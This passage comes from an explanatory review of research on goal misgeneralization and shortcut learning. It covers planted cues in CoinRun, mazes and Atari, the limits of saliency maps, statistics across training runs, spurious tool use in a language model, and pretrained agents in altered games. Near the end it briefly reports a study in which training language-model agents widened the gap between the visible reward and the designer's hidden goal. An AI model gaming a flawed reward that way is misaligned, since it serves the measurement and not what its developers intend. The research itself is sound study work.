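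ACE practiced on levels with moved coins, and the standard agent didn't. Separating the effect of practice from the effect of choosing the right goal would require giving the standard agent the same extra training, with a reward for reaching the end. The replays are more direct evidence, because ACE turned back for the coin where the standard agent stayed at the wall. But the method is proprietary, so other groups may find it hard to check.

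### Is the agent pursuing a goal at all?

Langosco and colleagues also tried to put a number on whether behavior looks goal-directed, using an earlier framework called "agents and devices". It compares two explanations for a trajectory τ, the path that a player took. In one, the player is an agent heading for some goal. In the other, it is a device with a fixed reaction to whatever it observes. Each explanation covers many possible goals R or devices d, so the calculation averages over them:

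p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d)

The prior is how plausible each goal or device seems before anyone sees the path. One formal definition of goal misgeneralization counts behavior as goal-directed if p_agent is higher than p_device on average.

Suppose a path takes ten moves, and only one of the four possible moves at each step is correct. A device that moves at random would produce this path with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. An agent that heads for the square at the end and makes the correct move 90% of the time would produce it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If that square is one of 400 equally plausible goals, dividing by 400 gives about 0.09%, which is still over 900 times the random device's probability. The real calculation also includes cleverer devices.

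The researchers tested the measure in a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where any accessible square could be the goal. The two middle columns of the table give negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better explanation:

| Behavior | As an agent | As a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
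| Moves at random unless it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The measure correctly identifies the incompetent player in the third row. It gives the same probability to the players in the second and fourth rows because both are pursuing a goal, but their rewards differ.

These paths came from simple rules, such as "take the shortest path to the old goal", rather than from a trained network, so the table shows that the measure works in clear cases. A network that followed such a rule only part of the time would be a harder test.

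The method doesn't scale to games like CoinRun. A grid has an obvious list of goals, one for each square, but a CoinRun agent might be pursuing the coin, the end wall, the right-hand side or something nobody has thought of, and there's no obvious way to judge how plausible each goal is. Training a new agent for each goal is one way to find out how an agent with that goal would behave, but it's impractical for a long list. The devices in the grid responded only to the type of square in front of them, whereas a table of responses to every possible Procgen picture would be impossibly large. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable, and add that the division into agents and devices doesn't suit systems of several agents.

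Brown and Young used a cheaper test, which checks whether an agent's choices are consistent with each other. They gave each object a score and assumed that

P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score_A − score_B))

If object A scores one point more than object B, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. The 24 scores, one for each object, were fitted to three quarters of the 276 pairs of objects, then used to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. Erratic choices would not be so predictable, but an agent can still consistently prefer the wrong object.

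### What saliency maps leave open

Saliency maps may not be a reliable substitute for these comparisons. Blüml and colleagues pointed out that in Pong, the maps misled viewers about which object the agent was following.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers, and only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Some claims were too vague for any experiment to refute, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

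Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim about Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a gap in the bricks, and researchers took this as a sign that the agent aims the ball at such tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways, the highlight should have moved with the gap. It didn't, and it depended heavily on where on the screen the gap was.

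Amidar gave them an example that is closer to a planted cue. The maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's character, so the agent might have been using the score to track its progress along a memorized route. They changed the displayed number in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every so often;
- replacing it with random numbers;
- holding it at one value for the whole game;
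- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

All four changes to the displayed score affected the agent's reward, often because it died early, and the resets and random numbers clearly hurt its performance. Yet the saliency of the score followed nearly the same pattern as in an ordinary game. Across the changes, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The saliency map therefore couldn't have been used to predict which changes would hurt the agent, and only the experiment showed that the display mattered. The experiment still doesn't prove that the agent memorized a route, since it may have done worse because it had never seen the score jump around.

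Many methods for making saliency maps blur or cover a patch of the screen and measure how much the network's output changes. The game could never produce such a picture, so the network's response may not reflect its normal play. Editing the game's state avoids this problem, but can change more than one thing. Atrey and colleagues call an edit "fat-hand" if it accidentally alters something else relevant, as when moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

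*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for using saliency more systematically, by measuring how an agent's attention changes during training. It cites earlier work in which the saliency maps of PPO agents on Atari came to resemble human gaze as the agents improved. Measurements like these can help a researcher choose which cue to test, but an agent could look at roughly the same places as a person and still rely on a shortcut.

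Planted cues can help address the lack of validation for saliency maps, because the researcher knows what the map should highlight. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) reports that the developers of one well-known saliency method for Atari verified it in only one case, an experiment in which they had inserted the relevant feature themselves.

### Editing the network

Changing a network's internal activity gives stronger evidence than mapping it, because the researcher can see whether the agent's behavior changes too. Mini and colleagues changed the activity of the 11 channels that marked the cheese in their maze-solving network.

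Control over the mouse was measured as the geometric mean of the network's probabilities for each move on the way to a chosen square. A value of 1 would mean the mouse was certain to go straight there. In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695.

Putting real cheese on the chosen square steered the mouse even better. The network therefore probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find. If editing the 11 channels in a similar network had no effect, that wouldn't show that the network ignored the cheese.

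The same approach could test the shortcut in Pong. A researcher would look for the part of the network that tracks the opponent's paddle, replace its activity with that from a frame where the paddle is higher, and see whether the agent moves up. The picture, including the ball, would stay the same, so an unfamiliar screen couldn't explain the result. The edited activity might still be unlike anything in normal play, so the researcher would also need a control edit using activity from another frame with the paddle at its original height.

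### Why a few training runs can mislead

Agents trained the same way can learn different rules, as the maze agents did when they chose between a gem and a line. An average over several runs can hide this difference. If six of eight blue-door agents learn to go to the goal and score 100% in swapped rooms, while the other two follow the paint and score 0%, the mean score is 75%.

Many researchers, including Blüml and colleagues, follow *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) and report the interquartile mean. This is the average of the middle half of the results, which makes it less sensitive to a few extreme runs. In the example, it leaves out the two best and two worst agents and comes to 100%, so it does not reflect the two agents that learned the shortcut.

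Real training runs do split this way. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 59 simulated control tasks, running each method 100 times per task. Only about 32% of the sets of scores were consistent with a bell curve. Others were lopsided or had two separate peaks.

In one task, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed. The usual summary, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, gave a range that didn't cover the failed runs' scores. As a simplified example, if 70% of runs score 100 and 30% score 0, the mean is 70 and the standard deviation is about 46. The range is then 24 to 116, which excludes every failure and extends beyond the highest possible score.

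A confidence interval for the mean or interquartile mean doesn't solve this, because it measures uncertainty about the average and shrinks as the number of runs grows. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting how far apart the runs themselves are:

spread = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

For the simplified pendulum example, this gives 100%, a clear warning that the runs disagree. They also suggest highlighting the learning curves of a poor, a middling and a good run. Their tasks had no planted cues, but an agent that learns one of two rules would produce scores with two peaks.

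Small samples can also miss the shortcut altogether. The table gives the chance that none of the trained agents learns it:

| Share of agents that learn the shortcut | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

If none of three training runs produces an agent that relies on the shortcut, the true share of agents that learn it could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. A researcher needs nine runs to have a 95% chance of detecting a shortcut that 30% of agents learn.

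More test episodes can't make up for too few training runs. Armstrong and colleagues tested their standard agent on 50,000 levels, enough to measure its success rate to within about half a percentage point, but they describe training only one such agent. An agent trained with a different random seed might have behaved differently. In small mazes that take minutes to train on, researchers can train dozens of agents and count how many follow each rule.

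## How far do findings from planted cues carry beyond these games?

Even with good controls and many training runs, a planted-cue test covers one cue in one game, usually with one kind of agent. If the agent relies on the cue, the result proves that the training method can produce shortcuts. It is much weaker evidence of how often the method produces them elsewhere, because the researcher picked a cue that suited the experiment.

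### Cues that a researcher can see, remove and name

The number printed on the Atari screen is easy to see, and the researchers know it is there and can cover it without changing the game. Cues that arise by accident may have none of these properties.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that many of their maze agents depended on a single color channel, a cue that people can't see. Nobody had listed it as a possible shortcut, and identifying it took more than 1,000 agents and 10 million test episodes.

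Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for rare behavior by training 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed, and testing each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A researcher who trained ten agents would have about a 2% chance of getting one like it. They suggest that large models could also have such outliers, but retraining a frontier model hundreds of times to look for them isn't feasible.

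Other cues are hard to remove. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, give the example of a self-driving car that trains where traffic is heavy by day and sparse at night. Brightness doesn't cause traffic, but the car's policy may link the two and fail when a special event fills the roads after dark. A tester can't remove brightness from a street scene the way they could remove a number from the corner of a game screen.

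Ding and colleagues therefore model the hidden cause behind such a correlation, in this case human activity, and look for the policy with the best return under the worst plausible change in that cause. Earlier methods guard against small, unstructured disturbances. Ding and colleagues prove that, for some problems, policies from these earlier methods fall short by at least an eighth of the highest possible return, whatever size of disturbance they allow for. Their method beat the alternatives on eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, but a designer still has to decide which hidden causes might change.

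Passing a planted-cue test is evidence only that an agent doesn't rely on that cue. An agent that ignores the printed number in Pong may still rely on the score display, as some imitation-trained agents did.

### Small networks and familiar tests

Most of the agents in these studies are small networks, each trained from scratch on a single game. Brown and Young's maze agents have 4.8 million parameters, while a modest language model has several billion. Brown and Young acknowledge as limitations that they tested only one network design, one training algorithm and one type of maze.

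Tests can also lose their value once researchers know them. Blüml and colleagues warn that agents may overfit to HackAtari's published variations as the collection becomes popular. This could happen even if nobody trains an agent on the variations. If researchers try 20 methods and publish the one that does best against the lazy enemy in Pong, they have used that variation to choose the method, so the score no longer measures how well the method handles a change it wasn't chosen for.

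Blüml and colleagues think that if an agent learns only from the original game and solves enough variations of it, the agent is likely to be pursuing the intended goal. New variations would strengthen that argument. The rewritten games in JAXtari should help, since Delfosse and colleagues can often create a variation with a few lines of code, although they caution that not every modification is a meaningful test.

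### How well a cue predicts, and how easy it is to pick up

An agent's choice of cue depends on how reliably the cue predicts reward, which counterexamples reduce, and on how easily the agent's network can extract the cue from its observations. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties predictivity and availability, and vary them separately in an artificial classification task.

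Each example in the task has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers. One number, z_c, is the core feature and the other, z_s, is the shortcut. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label:

ρ = P(y = sign(z))

The core feature was right 90% of the time, and the shortcut was right equally often or less. The network received 100 input values, which mixed the two features:

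x = a_s z_s w_s + a_c z_c w_c

Here w_s and w_c are fixed random directions, and a_s and a_c set the strength of each feature. Raising a_s makes the shortcut more prominent in the input without making it more accurate.

Some reliance on the shortcut can be sensible, because it carries real information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier:

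bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

Hermann and colleagues found that when both features were right 90% of the time, the networks favored the more available one. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature, the networks relied on it too much even if it was right only 85% of the time. The bias was larger in deeper networks and small in purely linear ones. The researchers also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that availability biases a simple nonlinear network but not a linear one.

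The same effect appeared in pictures of a circle and a square, where the color of each object carried one of the features. A standard image network relied too much on the larger object, even when it was less predictive. None of these networks played a game, but the results suggest that a 5% counterexample rate could have very different effects for a large, bright cue and a faint one.

Most game studies vary only a feature's predictivity. Among those described here, only the study by Abdel Sadek and colleagues also varies availability, by changing how many of the observation's grids mark the dish in Cheese on a Dish. Agents needed fewer counterexamples when fewer grids marked it. Hermann and colleagues also repeat a feature as one way to increase its availability. A fuller experiment would test more levels of availability and use pictures, where size and contrast also matter.

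Procgen isn't ideal for studying visual difficulty on its own because making its levels harder changes both the picture and the task, as de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sliding Puzzles Gym*. They instead use a sliding-tile puzzle with tiles cut from a photograph, which lets a researcher change the number of training photographs without changing the rules. Agents learned more slowly with more photographs, and agents that solved every puzzle made from their training photographs still failed on new photographs. The puzzle has no planted cue, but a researcher could use the same approach to make a true goal harder to recognize without changing how to reach it.

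Brown and Young's mazes show how availability might work when two features predict reward equally well. An agent that trains on a red cross could learn to value red, the cross shape or both. Their model gives each feature a salience s, which controls how quickly the agent comes to value it. In the simplest version, where training starts from zero and features don't affect each other, the share of the object's value that goes to its shape is

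s_shape² / (s_shape² + s_color²)

If shape has a salience of 2 and color a salience of 1, shape gets 4/5 of the value. The agent would then usually choose a blue cross over a red ring, although red had been just as good a guide in training. In the full model, training on one feature can also change the value of another. With 57 fitted numbers shared across 298 agents, the model predicted their preferences better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, including one that ignored everything before the last stage of training.

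### Has the agent made a mistake?

In many of these experiments, the cue and the goal appear together in every training level. An agent that always runs right in CoinRun follows a rule that fits everything it observed in training. It seems unfair to call this an error, because nothing in its training indicated that the goal was the coin rather than the right-hand end of the level.

The usual reply is that the test measures which rule a given agent tends to learn when several rules earn the same reward in training. Developers need to know this because they usually want one particular rule and will use the agent in situations where the rules lead to different actions.

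This is a good reply, but accepting it means that "confusion" and "misgeneralization" describe a mismatch with the designer's intention rather than a faulty inference from the evidence. It also means that a learner that earns more reward on the same levels wouldn't necessarily do better on the test. The missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as new levels, the network's built-in tendencies or a person.

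In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when training includes a person's intention. Their agent entered a room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. During training, the right object was unique in color, shape and texture, so the agent could identify it by any one of them. In the test, one object had a unique color, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture.

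Agents that learned from reward alone tended to choose by color, the easiest feature to learn. Other agents also learned to predict short explanations, such as that a choice was right because of the object's shape. The explanations didn't change the reward, and the agents didn't receive them in the test. Yet these agents chose by the feature in their explanations more than 85% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues trained only three agents per condition, but the effect was large. This result supports the view that the original agents could learn the other rules but had no reason to prefer them.

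The objection is much weaker when training includes counterexamples. In the traffic grid, about 2% of the recorded steps show that obeying the yellow tile is suboptimal. An agent that still obeys the tile there gets part of its training data wrong, whatever the designer intended. Hermann and colleagues' bias measure handles such cases well because it compares the network with the best use of the available evidence. Regret makes a similar comparison in the cheese mazes.

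### Text tags and a search tool

The closest recent parallel in language models is *Spurious Tool Use*, in which Yang and colleagues planted cues in written questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from search, and 500 math problems, which usually benefit from code. The model generated eight answers to each question, and training reinforced those that did better than the group's average.

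In each main experiment, one of the two sets of questions carried a tag. Some factual questions, for example, began with a label that looked like a record number from a web index. The tag did not affect whether a question needed a search. Afterward, Yang and colleagues gave the model math problems with and without the tag and compared how often it searched.

The model searched on 40.1% of problems from GSM8K, a grade-school math dataset, when the web-index label was present, compared with 0.9% without it. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without, so a test that scored only the answers would have missed the shortcut. A model trained without any cue searched on only 1.5% of the labeled problems.

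Yang and colleagues then varied how reliably the cue went with search, but only for one cue, an instruction to put the final answer between a pair of tags. The table shows how many percentage points more often the model searched when a math problem included this instruction. DeepMath is a harder set of problems, from the same source as the training problems.

| Cued training questions paired with search | Increase on DeepMath | Increase on GSM8K |
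|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut was clear at 80% and above and mostly absent at 70% and below. The small increases in the last two rows are similar to those in a model trained without the cue. But each row comes from a single training run, so the sharp change between 70% and 80% might move or become more gradual with other random seeds.

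The shortcut survived at 80%, where a fifth of the cued questions broke the link. In the grid games, about 10% counterexamples or fewer were enough to remove it. These percentages aren't directly comparable. Yang and colleagues trained for only 30 updates of 64 questions each, or about two passes through the questions, and the shortcut might have faded with longer training, as it did in the traffic grid. An unnecessary search also often doesn't reduce the model's reward, because the model can ignore the results and still answer correctly. A CoinRun agent that runs past a misplaced coin loses the whole reward, so each counterexample gives a stronger training signal against the shortcut.

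Yang and colleagues attached tags that suggested programming, such as a Python file header, to the math problems in training. The tags had almost no effect, and the researchers think this is because the model barely improved at math. Its accuracy on math stayed between 45% and 50% during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%.

Yang and colleagues swapped the tags between the two tasks to check whether the tags themselves were the problem. Search-related tags on math problems produced no clear shortcut to Python. Programming tags on factual questions raised unnecessary searching by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search well. They conclude that a shortcut forms only once the model can use a tool reliably, and that it is much stronger if the cue's meaning fits the tool. The second conclusion has better evidence, because the first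 relies on comparing a tool the model learned to use well with one it didn't, and the two tools also differ in other ways.

Their remedy adds a penalty for unnecessary tool calls:

total reward = reward for the answer − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

A second language model decides whether each call was necessary. With this penalty, the cues raised searching on math problems by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on those problems held up. But these results cover only math problems, where a model that had stopped searching entirely would look just as good. They don't show how often the model still searched when a factual question required it, which would be useful to know.

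This study follows the same procedure as the game experiments, including a control model trained without the cue. The main difference is that the language model had already learned what the cues usually mean, such as that a web-index label relates to searching. A network that starts from random values has no such associations with a blue door. This prior knowledge seems to have made the shortcut easier to learn.

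### Pretrained models in altered games

Prior knowledge could also help an agent resist a shortcut. A model that has read about mice and cheese might head for the cheese wherever it is. Researchers tested several pretrained models on altered games in 2026, but mostly to answer other questions.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, in MiniGrid. The model was given the whole grid as text and asked to reach the goal one move at a time. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance. An agent that had learned to go to the top right corner would have failed many of these tests. But nobody had trained GPT-OSS-20B on mazes with the goal in one place, so it had not learned that shortcut.

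Other grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves brought it closer to the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of about 100 runs, well above the 50% expected from choosing a path at random. Its success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

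Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress. The prompt may have contributed by explaining what the symbols for keys and doors meant. Either way, the key was a misleading cue that no experimenter had tied to reward.

Familiar meanings also led to worse results in two other studies, both using vision-language models, which take pictures and text. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) gives the models finished boards from four games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. The models judged the winner less accurately when the rules were reversed, although the boards were identical. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) uses a vision-language model to choose which past experiences a separate agent should learn from. The agent learned fastest when the model was given the normal pictures, and more slowly when the model was given misleading ones,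 such as keys drawn as lava. The agent's own view never changed, so the slowdown came from the model's choices.

A Pac-Man study is harder to interpret. In *Where It Breaks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to play on mazes written out as text. One saved version of the model cleared 77 of 96 games on new mazes of the same difficulty, but none of 96 at the next level. That level changed the maze's size and structure and raised the number of pellets from 118 to 192. The model might have relied on something about the training layouts, or the new level might have been too hard. To find out, Wang and colleagues would need to change the size, structure and number of pellets one at a time.

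*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) also uses grid worlds but is about a different problem. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in text games where the visible reward leaves out part of what the designer wants. Training widened the gap between the visible reward and the hidden one. In those games the reward is flawed, whereas in a planted-cue experiment the reward is correct and the training levels are misleading.

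Robots provide the strongest evidence that pretraining doesn't prevent shortcuts. Vision-language-action models start from a pretrained model and learn to control a robot from recorded demonstrations. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that three such models still did well on a set of simulated tasks without the written instructions, because the scene alone was often enough to identify the task. In *PerturBot* (2026), an object held near the camera on a robot's wrist could lead the robot away from the object named in its instructions.

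According to *PerturBot*, more demonstrations of the same kind can raise a robot's success rate without making it rely less on shortcuts. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) similarly argues that extra data helps only if it adds the variation that was missing. The same was true in CoinRun, where the missing variation was in the coin's position, which never changed during training.

None of these studies shows whether pretraining makes an agent more or less likely to rely on a planted cue. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have planted a cue in MiniGrid, Atari or Procgen and compared a pretrained agent with one trained from scratch on the same levels. Delfosse and colleagues mention that JAXtari could be used for a related test of whether the common sense of large pretrained models helps them cope with altered Atari games.

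A direct comparison could use two copies of one network, one with pretrained weights and one with random weights. Both would train on mazes with the cheese in the corner and then be tested on mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a cue that looks important but isn't, such as a useless key that always lies next to the goal in training. If prior knowledge works as it did with the search tool, the pretrained copy might do better with the cheese and worse with the key.
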